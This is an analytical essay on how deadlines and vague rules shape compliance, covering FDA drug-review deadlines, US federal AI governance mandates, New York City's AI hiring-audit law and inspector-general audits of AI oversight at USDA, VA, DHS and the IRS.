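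Until 1992 the FDA had no time limits on its reviews of new drugs. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act then let it charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency accepted review deadlines. It had to review nine in ten applications on time, within six months for priority drugs and 12 months for most others (10 months after 1997). If it failed, it could lose tens of millions of dollars that paid its staff, a much stronger penalty than coverage in FedScoop.

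In 2008 the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter published a study with Zucker and Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. In the first version, 14 percent of the near-deadline drugs later had serious safety problems, compared with 3 percent of the others. The FDA objected that the data contained errors. Carpenter conceded that the study had missed "four or five" black-box warnings, the strongest label warnings, but replied that the FDA's own records had missed some too.

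KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15 percent (about 13) later received a black-box warning or left the market, compared with 5 percent (about 11) of 226 other drugs. At the lower rate, only four or five of the near-deadline drugs would have had such problems. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that wide, but with so few drugs, four or five missing warnings would change the comparison a lot.

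Carpenter and colleagues returned to the question in 2012 with more data. They first examined the timing of approvals for 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the rate at which the FDA approved drugs that were still waiting. Under the new law, the rate for priority drugs was eight times as high in the sixth month, just before the deadline, as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had dropped to about a twelfth of its peak. Before the law, the rate in the sixth month had been low. For standard drugs, approvals surged in the twelfth month until the deadline moved to ten months, and then they surged in the tenth. It is hard to explain that shift except by the deadline.

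They then followed 337 drugs approved from 1993 onwards. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. Withdrawals are rare, so the second estimate probably rests on few cases. Both comparisons adjust for the disease a drug treats, how new that kind of treatment was and how many of its maker's drugs had already been approved. Data from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that reviews suffer most in their last stage, when officials settle the wording of the label and plan how to manage known risks.

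The FDA's economists weren't persuaded. Clark Nardinelli, who had written to the journal for the agency in 2008, later responded to the new paper with two co-authors. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that it still contained clear errors and left out obvious differences between the drugs. When they corrected the data and accounted for those differences, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli had an institutional interest in that result, but the objection is serious. The FDA doesn't choose at random which drugs to approve just before the deadline. If difficult applications take longer and the drugs involved also turn out to be riskier, drugs approved near the deadline would look worse even if nobody had rushed them.

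Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. No formal quota explains the pattern. Drugs approved at those times were associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, and the association was strongest for the drugs that regulators had rushed most. A drug's difficulty has no obvious connection with the calendar, so this evidence is somewhat less open to the FDA's objection. The objection could still apply, because officials may choose which drugs to finish before a holiday.

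The effect on timing is therefore well established, and the effect on safety is likely but disputed. The FDA's deadlines came with money. In 2008 fees paid for about half of the $680 million that the agency planned to spend on new-drug reviews. Its drug centre had grown from 1,041 staff in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, although that period begins well before the fees. If deadlines harmed the work of a regulator that was hiring, extra staff may not fully protect an agency from the effect. OMB told agencies in its memo to "allocate appropriate resources" to the requirements but gave them no money to do so.

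### Why set a deadline at all

Without a deadline, an agency can put off a decision for years. The FDA once approved most new medicines within a few months, according to the Harvard Gazette, but it added review steps after disasters such as thalidomide and gradually became much slower. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review took 33 months in 1991, just before the deadlines, and 19 months in 2001. The fees and extra reviewers must have caused some of that improvement. Still, a patient with a fatal disease may not live another 14 months, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines could do more good than harm overall.

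The case for a deadline is in one respect stronger for AI that an agency already uses than for a new drug. A drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, so a slow review at least protects people from an unsafe one. A fraud detector that is already running keeps flagging claims while its test is delayed. Without a deadline, the agency could go on using an untested system indefinitely.

The April deadline seems to have stopped a few systems. The VA retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to an earlier stage, and the State Department retired one that had been a pilot. The Department of Labor told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. Outsiders can't be sure that the deadline was the reason or that the tools were unsafe. Still, an agency protects the public better by switching off a tool it can't test in time than by filling in nine fields for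 it.

How much a deadline protects people depends on what happens when it passes. Under OMB's memo, agencies are supposed to stop using a tool that hasn't been tested by the deadline. But a developer can release a model once the 30 days for federal cyber testing are over, even if the testers haven't finished. Governments can also postpone a deadline, as the European Union has done with parts of its AI Act. This gives testers more time, but systems already in use can run untested for longer.

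## How vague instructions let agencies and firms comply on paper

Even with a generous deadline, an agency can comply only on paper if the order is unclear about what is due. Suppose a legislature tells agencies to "test AI systems for accuracy and report the results" without saying more. The benefits agency with the fraud tool could respond in any of these ways.

| What the order leaves open | The agency's cheapest response |
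|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Decide that the duty falls on the contractor that runs the tool |
| What counts as AI | Call the tool statistics |
| What to test | Run the vendor's demonstration data through the tool |
| How good is good enough | Report that the tool wrongly flags one honest claimant in five, and keep using it |
| What silence means | Publish nothing, as an agency with no AI would |

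An outsider would struggle to prove that any of these broke the order. The official who chose one might also be sincere, since a contractor's tool really could fall outside a badly written law. Vague wording also takes up staff time at a conscientious agency. Before the agency tests anything, someone who understands the tool has to work out with a lawyer whether the order applies, and in a short-staffed agency that is probably the person who would otherwise be running the test.

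### Forty-five federal requirements in 2022

In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) checked how far the US government had carried out three of its own AI mandates: a 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI, a 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They split the texts into 45 requirements by picking out each instruction that someone "shall publish" or "shall consider" something. Between late October and mid-November 2022, they looked for public evidence that each requirement had been met. When the wording was ambiguous, they gave the agency the benefit of the doubt.

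Fewer than 40 percent of the requirements could be verified as implemented. The paper's detailed count is lower, with 11 implemented, seven not implemented by the deadline and 26 that couldn't be confirmed either way. (Those figures add up to 44. The paper also puts the first group at 27 percent, which fits 12 better than 11.) The 26 are the most relevant here because many instructions had no deadline or didn't call for a public document, so an agency could have obeyed or ignored them without leaving a public record.

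Agencies were somewhat more likely to carry out requirements in the two executive orders that had a deadline and a specific product. But they had carried out none of the four dated requirements in the AI in Government Act, including one to create a federal job category for AI specialists.

The 2019 order also required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for regulating AI. Neither the order nor OMB's guidance listed those agencies. Lawrence and colleagues asked a member of the responsible committee which agencies were covered, got no answer, and drew up their own list of 41. About 18 months after the deadline, only five of them had published a plan. The Department of Transportation, which regulates aircraft and car safety, had not.

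The Department of Energy published a plan with "None" in every section. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 statutes that let it regulate AI, 10 regulatory barriers and four planned actions. Both departments count equally in a tally of published plans. Energy's answer might be correct, but a reader can't tell how hard the department looked.

For the AI use case inventories, which the 2020 order required, the result depends on which agencies the researchers counted.

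| Agencies, counting sub-agencies separately | Total | Without an inventory | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that the order might cover | 220 | 168 | 76% |
| More than 400 employees | 125 | 78 | 62% |
| Already known to use AI | 49 | 23 | 47% |

An agency without an inventory may have no AI, and the order didn't specify whether such an agency had to report that. The last row therefore uses an earlier survey that had identified agencies using machine learning. The paper's finding that nearly half of agencies had failed to publish an inventory even though they demonstrably used AI comes from this row. The survey was about three years old by then and defined AI more narrowly than the order did, so it probably missed some agencies that used AI.

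Some published inventories had obvious omissions. Customs and Border Protection left out the facial recognition system it uses to check travellers, although it had built a public website about that system. The Department of Housing and Urban Development reported no relevant uses of AI, but the earlier survey had found at least one.

Lawrence and colleagues relied on public documents, so they couldn't distinguish an agency that did the work without publishing it from one that did nothing. The count of 45 also weights minor and major duties equally. They attribute the poor results to a lack of capacity made worse by ambiguity, but they didn't measure any agency's staff. They accept that agencies may also have taken the 2020 order less seriously because President Trump signed it shortly before leaving office. After they released their findings in December 2022, at least eight agencies posted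 an inventory or an explanation. Those agencies had apparently been able to comply, which suggests that inattention was a bigger problem for some of them than a shortage of engineers.

### Fuller files and borrowed headings

In 2024 OMB closed two of the gaps with a memo. It gave each covered agency 60 days to name a chief AI officer and 180 days to publish either a plan for complying with the memo or a statement that it didn't use covered AI and didn't expect to.

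*Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) found a large improvement by October 2024, when 30 of the 35 largest agencies (86 percent) had published a plan or a statement, some a few weeks late. Comparing this with the earlier 12 percent slightly overstates the improvement, because large agencies have more people to write plans. The rate was 64 percent when smaller agencies were included and sub-agencies were counted as part of their parent departments. The improvement may not have lasted, given how many large agencies FedScoop found without a plan under the next memo in 2025.

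OMB also gave agencies a template for the plans. Wang and colleagues inferred its contents from wording that recurred across 42 plans. Thirty-five used its subheadings, and 11 copied the same prompt word for word, including the instruction to "describe any barriers to the responsible use of AI".

Shared headings are harmless and make plans easier to compare. The drop in answers as the questions became more specific is a better sign of thin content. On generative AI, which produces text or images, 25 agencies said they had written internal guidance, 14 said they had set up safeguards, and nine explained how the safeguards worked. The Social Security Administration reported blocking general staff access to outside generative AI services, which an auditor could check from any staff computer. The memo didn't require agencies to answer every prompt, so the vaguer plans also complied.

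Agencies could also easily meet the instruction to name a chief AI officer by giving the title to someone who already had a senior job. Of the 80 officers whom agencies had publicly named, 71 (89 percent) held another post, most often chief information officer. Only one came from outside government. OMB allowed double roles, and a full-time officer would be a waste in a small agency with two or three AI tools. But officers at larger agencies told the researchers that a dedicated post had advantages, because answering Congress, auditors and reporters took so much time.

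Budget requests give some idea of how many people supported each agency's chief AI officer. For the 2025 financial year, 94 of 266 agencies mentioned AI activities in their requests, and 60 of those gave AI its own line. The Defense Department asked for $435 million for its digital and AI office. Elsewhere, requests to support the chief AI officer averaged $270,000, which would probably pay for one or two people. Only 20 agencies asked for staff for the officer, and none outside Defense asked for more than nine.

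In its plan, the Department of Commerce described AI governance as "broadly unfunded". That supports the capacity explanation, although an agency that never asked for money can't put all the blame on Congress. Funding requests are imperfect evidence, since some agencies may have paid for AI oversight out of their general technology budgets, and others may have expected a refusal. Wang and colleagues concluded from their interviews with officers that the early focus on compliance, with its short deadlines, risked creating a culture of "compliance theater".

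### Employers who decide whether the law applies to them

Vague wording can help private firms as much as it helps agencies. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor check it for racial and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

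New York City's AI hiring law applies only if the tool "substantially assists" or replaces human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), under the city's rules this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgment or other evidence.

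Suppose two firms rent the same program for scoring CVs. The first bases 50 percent of each decision on the score, 30 percent on an interview and 20 percent on a work sample. It needs an audit because the score counts for more than any other factor. The second gives the score and the interview 40 percent each, so it needs no audit unless it uses the score to overrule someone. Applicants can't see the weights, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge a firm's conclusion that it needs no audit. The first firm could therefore avoid the audit by changing the weights in its internal policy, much as federal agencies took AI tools out of the high-impact category by relabelling them.

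A firm that accepts that the law applies still has a lot of choice in how it complies. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. The rules also largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

The calculation that Local Law 144 requires is exact. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides the share of each group that the tool advances by the share for the most successful group. If the tool advances 80 of 200 men (40 percent) and 30 of 100 women (30 percent), the women's "impact ratio" is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The law sets no minimum, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*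 (2024) notes that it imposes no duty on an employer whose audit finds a disparity. An employer could publish the 0.75 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

### What 391 employers published

A few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the required documents as a job seeker would (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students searched each employer's website and its pages on two job sites for up to 30 minutes. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

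The study can't show how many of the roughly 95 percent of employers with no audit on their websites were breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool. It might still be waiting for an auditor, or have an audit that it preferred to hide. It might also have emailed its notices to applicants, or posted everything on a page that the students didn't find. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, meaning that outsiders can't tell a violation from an exemption. Of the 26 employers that replied when the researchers contacted them, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

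Employers also have a financial reason not to publish a bad audit. The study puts the maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, while a bad audit on a public website could become evidence in a federal discrimination case that costs far more. Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios are below 0.8, which looks suspiciously good. In a companion study, auditors said many hiring tools, possibly most, fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

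The sample leans towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students looked when the law was new, so the rates may not hold for other employers or later years. One employer also told the researchers that it had stopped using these tools for New York jobs, which the law's supporters might well count as a success.

### One problem or seventeen

The New York State Comptroller, who audits the city's agencies, examined the department's enforcement in a report published in December 2025. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department had reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who conducted them,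 the data and methods, and public posting.

The 17 are potential violations, and the department might have been able to explain some of them. Even so, such a wide gap suggests that the reviewers mostly checked whether an audit existed. All 32 companies had also published something, so the comparison left out employers that had published nothing.

The department said it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. But when the auditors called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper, and one operator told the caller to complain to the employer. The department argued that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it was unlikely to get any if most complaints weren't reaching it.

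A staff shortage would explain why the department didn't investigate thousands of silent employers, but it is a weaker excuse for how the department handled the 32 reviews. The department didn't use its formal workbook for investigations or consult the technical experts in the city's Office of Technology and Innovation. The city already employed those experts, so this part of the failure looks more like poor management, as at NIST's vulnerability database.

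The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to consult the technology office and to ask employers for demonstrations of their tools. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors found. Accounts of its powers differ. Wright and colleagues write that the law does not let the department investigate on its own initiative, while Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement but the department rarely uses it.

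WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff, a new research division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. Levine's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing city laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). A larger team could recheck 32 published audits fairly quickly. But it would have to ask each employer that has published no audit what tools it uses and how much weight it gives them, and then decide whether to believe the answer.

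### Would precise wording help?

Lawyers call a precise instruction, such as "publish the impact ratio for each group," a rule, and an open one, such as "make sure the tool is fair," a standard. Legislators have good reasons to prefer standards for AI, and one is that detailed rules go out of date quickly. For example, the 2020 executive order exempted AI "embedded within common commercial products" from the inventories. That probably seemed harmless, but ChatGPT appeared two years later. Lawrence and colleagues point out that an agency's reliance on ChatGPT could matter a great deal, however common the product is.

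Frequent updates also cause problems. The Treasury Department complained in its 2024 plan that federal definitions of AI kept changing. A single set of detailed rules may also suit agencies poorly if some run hundreds of AI tools and others are only starting. Wang and colleagues doubt that uniform requirements are appropriate for every agency.

Precise rules can also produce box-ticking, as Local Law 144 shows. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 bias audits they could find up to November 2024. Most reported ratios that didn't suggest a violation of the 0.8 guideline. But many applicants don't state their race or sex, and when the researchers accounted for this missing data, the ratios could often fall below 0.8.

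In an invented example, a tool advances 120 of 300 men (40 percent) and 102 of 300 women (34 percent), so the auditor publishes a ratio of women's rate to men's of 0.85. That ratio leaves out another 200 applicants who didn't give their sex. If 100 of them were men and 100 were women, and the tool advanced 40 of the men and 20 of the women, the full rates are 40 percent and 30.5 percent, and the true ratio is about 0.76. The auditor applied the formula correctly, but the published ratio makes the gap look smaller than it is.

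The formula can also measure the wrong thing. For tools that score candidates, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. A tool could place equal shares of men and women in the top half while filling the top tenth almost entirely with men. If the employer interviews only the top tenth, the audit misses the discrimination. A legal minimum of 0.8 would make the result matter more, but it would also give employers a stronger reason to choose whichever data put them just above it.

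These are good objections to fixing a single measure of fairness in law, but they apply much less to specifying whom an order covers and what it means when an agency files nothing. A list of covered agencies is easy to update, and a duty to declare "we use none" would hardly ever need updating. Federal experience in 2024 suggests that such duties get more agencies to file, though OMB and the White House were also paying closer attention by then. For Local Law 144, Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simplified score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. Employers could then no longer avoid coverage by saying they give the score little weight. The change would also bring in many minor tools and add to the work of a department that has struggled with 32 companies.

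It is harder to settle in advance what to test and how well a system must do. If the law requires only an "adequate" test, a skilled reviewer has to judge each one, and a weak agency will tend to accept whatever it receives. With a precise rule, most of the thinking is done when the rule is written, and a less expert reviewer can then spot a missing table or an auditor with a financial stake in the employer. Short-staffed agencies therefore have the most to gain from precise rules, provided the rules are good. The European Union has left much of that detail to technical standards, many of which are still missing. Reviewers also have to apply the rules, even when they have a formula and a workbook, as New York's did.

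## What inspectors general found behind the paperwork

Unlike reporters and academics, who rely mostly on what federal agencies publish, inspectors general and GAO can demand internal files and question the officials responsible. They can therefore compare a department's filings with what its staff did. Between January 2025 and June 2026, they reported on AI at the Departments of Agriculture, Veterans Affairs and Homeland Security and at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

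Auditors often choose a subject because they or Congress expect trouble, so these four agencies may be worse than average. The reports are more useful for explaining why checks didn't happen, because the auditors looked for causes and didn't all find the same one.

### Systems running without a sign-off

The Department of Agriculture's 2024 inventory listed 82 AI uses in operation. A 2014 departmental regulation requires every computer system to have an "authorization to operate" before it goes live. To grant it, a senior official reads the system's security file, orders any changes and formally accepts the remaining risk. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, published in May 2026, found that 73 of the 82 uses had no authorization when they went into operation. Two of the other nine lacked required documents, leaving seven with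 a complete file.

For 73 systems, no official had signed an authorization. Authorization is partly a paper exercise, and an authorized system can still be insecure, but it does require a named official to sign for the risk.

The inspectors also checked the department against seven requirements in OMB's 2025 memo. It had met four by appointing a chief AI officer, writing a compliance plan, releasing a strategy and publishing an inventory. (FedScoop hadn't found a compliance plan from the department in autumn 2025, so the department may have written one without posting it.) It had not updated its technology policies to cover AI, written a policy on generative AI or put the minimum practices for high-impact AI in place. The department had met the requirements that outsiders could most easily check, but it hadn't completed all the paperwork, since two of the three requirements it missed also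 called for documents.

The inspectors picked eight uses whose descriptions suggested they might be high-impact and asked for documents showing how the department had classified them. The chief information officer's staff had not performed or documented the required reviews. Because the inspectors hand-picked these eight cases, the results can't give a failure rate for all 82. Still, a department that hasn't identified its high-impact systems can't know which need testing, monitoring and an appeal process.

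The inventory was unreliable because the department compiled it by asking the owners of AI systems once a year to report what they had. The inspectors couldn't verify that it was complete, and warned that self-reporting can create "a false sense of security". A chatbot that an office started using in October might not be listed until the following autumn, or at all if the office ignored the request.

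The inspector general attributes all this to a process that "prioritized AI implementation over cybersecurity and governance controls". The report gives little direct evidence for this, such as interviews or figures on staff time, but the explanation fits the facts fairly well. The authorization rule was more than ten years old, so officials had had plenty of time to learn what it required. The department accepted the finding, and its written response doesn't mention a staff shortage.

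### Chatbots that draft patient notes

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had much more complete records. By April 2026, it had filled in every risk-management field for its 90 deployed high-impact AI uses. Those uses did not include two of its most widely available AI tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat.

VA GPT and Copilot Chat are general-purpose chatbots that staff may use with patient information. The VA had disclosed both but did not classify either as high-impact. Its 2025 inventory describes VA GPT as a tool for administrative tasks with more than 95,000 users, according to MeriTalk, and Military Times lists Copilot Chat among the commercial products in the VA's disclosure. Nextgov's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026) counts 215 high-impact uses in the inventory and 152 others. The VA put no uses in the category for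 AI that OMB presumes is high-impact but the agency has decided is not, so it may not have had to give written reasons for not classifying the chatbots as high-impact.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined how staff used the chatbots. Two employees had built an application for sharing prompts, the instructions a user types into a chatbot. It held 135 prompts, and the inspectors judged 79 to be clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarising. The prompts show that some staff use the tools for clinical work, but the VA has no way of measuring how often.

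The VA was also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a medical appointment and drafts the note. The department had classified the scribe as high-impact and required testing before use, monitoring and human oversight. A doctor who pasted a transcript of the same appointment into VA GPT could get a similar note with none of those safeguards. VA leaders told the inspectors that the chatbots were like search engines and that users were responsible for how they used them. The inspector general rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chatbot writes new text that may be wrong.

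The VA could argue that a draft note isn't "a principal basis" for a medical decision, since a clinician reads it first. After the inspector general's early warning in January 2026, an official told Nextgov that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that VA staff always make the decisions about care. The argument rests on a reasonable reading of OMB's definition, but it applies equally to the scribe, which the VA had classified as high-impact.

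The inspector general cites a 2025 study by Elham Asgari and colleagues, in which AI-written clinical notes had a fabrication rate of 1.5 percent. The researchers rated 44 percent of the fabrications as major, meaning they could have affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. If the rate is per sentence, 1,000 sentences would contain about 15 fabrications, six or seven of them major. The study didn't test the VA's chatbots, so their rates could be higher or lower.

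The VA had no good way to find out whether AI had caused problems. Its staff report medical errors and near misses to a system that receives about 180,000 submissions a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none. This doesn't establish that AI had caused no problems, because the form had no category for AI and nothing in a patient's record shows that a chatbot drafted it. A nurse who reported a wrong dose would probably file it as a medication error without knowing that the mistake began with a chatbot. The VA's patient-safety centre had asked in 2025 for AI to be added to the form's list of causes, but the Defense Department agency that shares the system had made no formal decision.

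The VA leaders in charge of AI had barely consulted the patient-safety centre, whose AI lead reported a single meeting with the VA's digital health office. One leader told the inspectors that the general approach was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The inspector general concluded that the emphasis on removing barriers had influenced decisions about oversight, and noted that OMB's memo encouraged this emphasis. The memo also tells agencies to match their safeguards to the expected risk, so the VA's leaders had followed only part of it.

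They did have a reason to hurry. In its AI strategy, the Department of Veterans Affairs (2025) estimated that VA GPT saved each user in a pilot about 10 hours a month at a cost of $1.25. If even half of that is right, clinicians and other staff would have lost a lot of time to a delay of several months. The strategy lists wider access to AI tools first among its five priorities and governance last, though the order is weak evidence of what people care about.

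Some of the missing safeguards were easy to supply. In January 2026, the VA Office of Inspector General (2026) warned in a preliminary memo that the VA had no standard process for managing AI risks. VA leaders then gave the patient-safety centre a seat on the subcommittee that assesses AI, and the centre planned to add AI to the reporting form. The larger fixes will take longer. The VA plans to finish rules for clinical use, including tests before deployment and continuing monitoring, by April 2027, a year after OMB's deadline for high-impact AI. All three of the inspector general's recommendations were still open in July 2026. By the time of the final report, the VA had switched on web search in Copilot Chat.

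### Reviewers who lost their jobs

A January 2025 audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the department couldn't adequately monitor whether its AI complied with privacy and civil-rights requirements "due to resource challenges", according to Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. The audit credited the department with an AI strategy, a chief AI officer, a task force and several working groups. But the department had never written a plan for carrying out the strategy, which dated from 2020.

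Two offices were responsible for that monitoring. The Privacy Office had no formal process for prioritizing reviews or checking that they were finished. In 2024 the department found several incomplete reviews, including some of generative AI tools. The Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties had drafted a method for assessing AI risks but hadn't finished it. Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) adds that it was unclear whether AI that might affect people's privacy or rights needed a privacy review.

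The department also kept poor data on its own AI. According to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*, it reported 13 uses at least a year late and had no standard process for validating what its agencies submitted. GAO had earlier checked the two cybersecurity entries in the department's inventory and found that one wasn't AI.

The inspector general made 20 recommendations, including that the department ensure its civil-rights office had enough resources to oversee AI. The department agreed with all of them. In March 2025, about two months after the audit, it sent dismissal notices to nearly all the staff of that office and two other internal oversight offices, according to *Denouncing into the Void*, an account by the human-rights group WOLA. The civil-rights office had employed around 140 people, and the department later planned to run it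 with far fewer, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump fires nearly all DHS civil rights and civil liberties employees*.

The audit came out within weeks of a change of administration, so the officials who accepted its recommendations may not have been the ones who ordered the cuts. A department spokesperson defended the cuts by saying that the offices had "obstructed immigration enforcement by adding bureaucratic hurdles", according to JURIST's *Trump administration confirms Department of Homeland Security oversight office cuts*. By then, the shortage that the inspector general had found in January was partly the result of deliberate policy.

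It is hard to tell how many of the 20 recommendations the department has carried out. Inspectors general normally account for open recommendations in twice-yearly reports to Congress. By the time the White House proposed its 2027 budget, the department's inspector general had been unable to post such a report for two cycles, according to FedScoop's *White House wants to downsize DHS inspector general office*. Funding lapses had limited the office's work, and the secretary of homeland security must also sign off on each report before it goes to Congress.

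GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026) counts 126 active AI uses at the IRS in June 2025, compared with the 10 that the agency reported in August 2022. Some of the growth came from listing older systems late, but the IRS had started 84 of the 126 within the previous three years. They include tools that choose tax returns to audit, answer taxpayers' questions and look for fraud.

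Between January and May 2025, the research unit most involved in this work lost 63 people who had spent some or all of their time on AI. Some of the most experienced specialists lost their jobs because they were recent hires still on probation. The team that oversees AI across the IRS lost more than three-quarters of its employees and contractors. The internal inventory of AI uses also grew from 107 in December 2024 to 126 in June, so each remaining team member had at least 4.7 times as many to track.

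Meanwhile, the chief information officer of the Treasury, the IRS's parent department, told all the department's technology offices in August 2025 to start building approved AI tools into their work immediately and called AI use "a baseline expectation". The IRS was under a hiring freeze, had not identified the AI skills it lacked and had no plan for replacing them. Officials told GAO they had been busy adapting to the reorganisation.

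Staff cuts can also weaken AI systems indirectly. IRS officials warned that fewer auditors would mean fewer audits, and so less data for training the models that select returns for audit. The IRS needs the same data to test those models, because it can learn whether a flagged return was wrong only by auditing it.

GAO found gaps in the IRS inventory too. More than a quarter of the entries didn't explain how the AI would benefit the agency. The inventory also left out several AI tools that contractors had supplied to help build criminal cases. A tool for spotting possible insider threats, begun in November 2022, didn't appear until June 2025. The 2025 cuts didn't cause all of these omissions, since some are older. But the overseers who left had also maintained the inventory, so it will probably be harder to keep accurate.

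GAO warned that the IRS risked deploying AI without the staff to make sure people use it responsibly. It didn't show that any particular IRS system had become less accurate or treated taxpayers unfairly. The staff shortage also slowed adoption in places. One technology team paused or suspended work on 10 of its 11 AI projects after losing half its staff and two support contracts.

### Too few people, unclear rules or other priorities

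The auditors' findings support all three explanations, in different proportions at each agency.

| | Lack of staff or money | Lack of clarity | Choice of priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | Not mentioned | No updated AI policies | Named as the cause: adoption came before controls |
| Veterans Affairs | Two "small teams" led the work, but the inspectors don't blame their size | No definition of permitted clinical uses | Leaders put quick access first |
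| Homeland Security | Named as the cause of weak privacy and civil-rights monitoring | Unclear when AI needed a privacy review | No plan for the strategy; cuts to oversight offices after the audit |
| IRS | Heavy losses, especially among overseers | Changing definitions of AI delayed some inventory entries | More AI planned during a hiring freeze, with no plan to replace lost skills |

The evidence is weakest for lack of clarity as a main cause. It made some failures easier. For example, the VA could treat a chatbot as an office tool because its inventory entry described only office work. But the VA had already decided how to handle AI that drafts clinical notes, and Agriculture's authorization rule left little room for interpretation.

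A shortage of staff is hard to tell apart from a choice of priorities, but it helps to estimate how much staff time the missing safeguard would have taken. The VA's leaders could have invited the patient-safety centre to a few meetings with almost no extra staff, and they did so soon after the inspector general complained. An organisation with more than 95,000 chatbot users could probably also have found time to test the shared prompts. If a clinician needed 10 minutes to compare a draft note with its source, checking 20 notes for each of the 79 clinical prompts would take about 263 hours, or less than a fifth of one person's working year.

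Agriculture's 73 missing authorizations would have taken much more work. If each took 300 hours, a figure made up for illustration, the total would be 21,900 hours, or a year's work for about 15 people. A department without those people couldn't have authorized every system quickly, however much its leaders cared about security.

The department could have waited to switch the systems on. NIST can't stop researchers from reporting software flaws, but a department largely controls how many AI tools it starts using. If it can review only 10 tools a year, it can limit itself to introducing that many. A shortage of reviewers therefore explains why reviews of the government's own AI are slow better than it explains why unreviewed systems are running.

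An agency isn't entirely free to make that choice. OMB's memo and the Treasury's instruction pushed officials to adopt AI quickly, so people senior to those the auditors interviewed may have made the decision. Waiting can also hurt the public. Taxpayers had nearly 25 million sessions with the IRS's voice bots and chatbots in the 2025 filing season, up from about 5 million the year before. If the IRS had switched the bots off until someone could check them, many of those taxpayers would have had to wait for a human just as the agency was losing staff. Job cuts can make an agency depend more on AI while leaving fewer people to examine it.

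The auditors' explanations also call for some caution. Inspectors general address their recommendations to department heads, who can change procedures but can't increase their own budgets, so poor management is more convenient to blame than a lack of money. Officials have the opposite incentive, because a shortage of resources excuses them and supports their next budget request. Auditors and officials disagreed in this way over NIST's vulnerability database. The inspector general at Agriculture cites no staffing figures, so a staff shortage could have contributed to the problems there without appearing in the report.

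### What an audit can prove

The auditors of Agriculture, the VA and the IRS mention no test of an AI system when describing their methods. Agriculture's inspectors worked remotely, interviewed officials, and compared documents with federal and departmental requirements. GAO checked whether the IRS had filled in its inventory fields and whether the dates were consistent, then looked elsewhere for missing entries. The VA's inspectors read policies, messages and minutes, and interviewed leaders. They classified the 79 clinical prompts by purpose but don't list running any of them among their methods.

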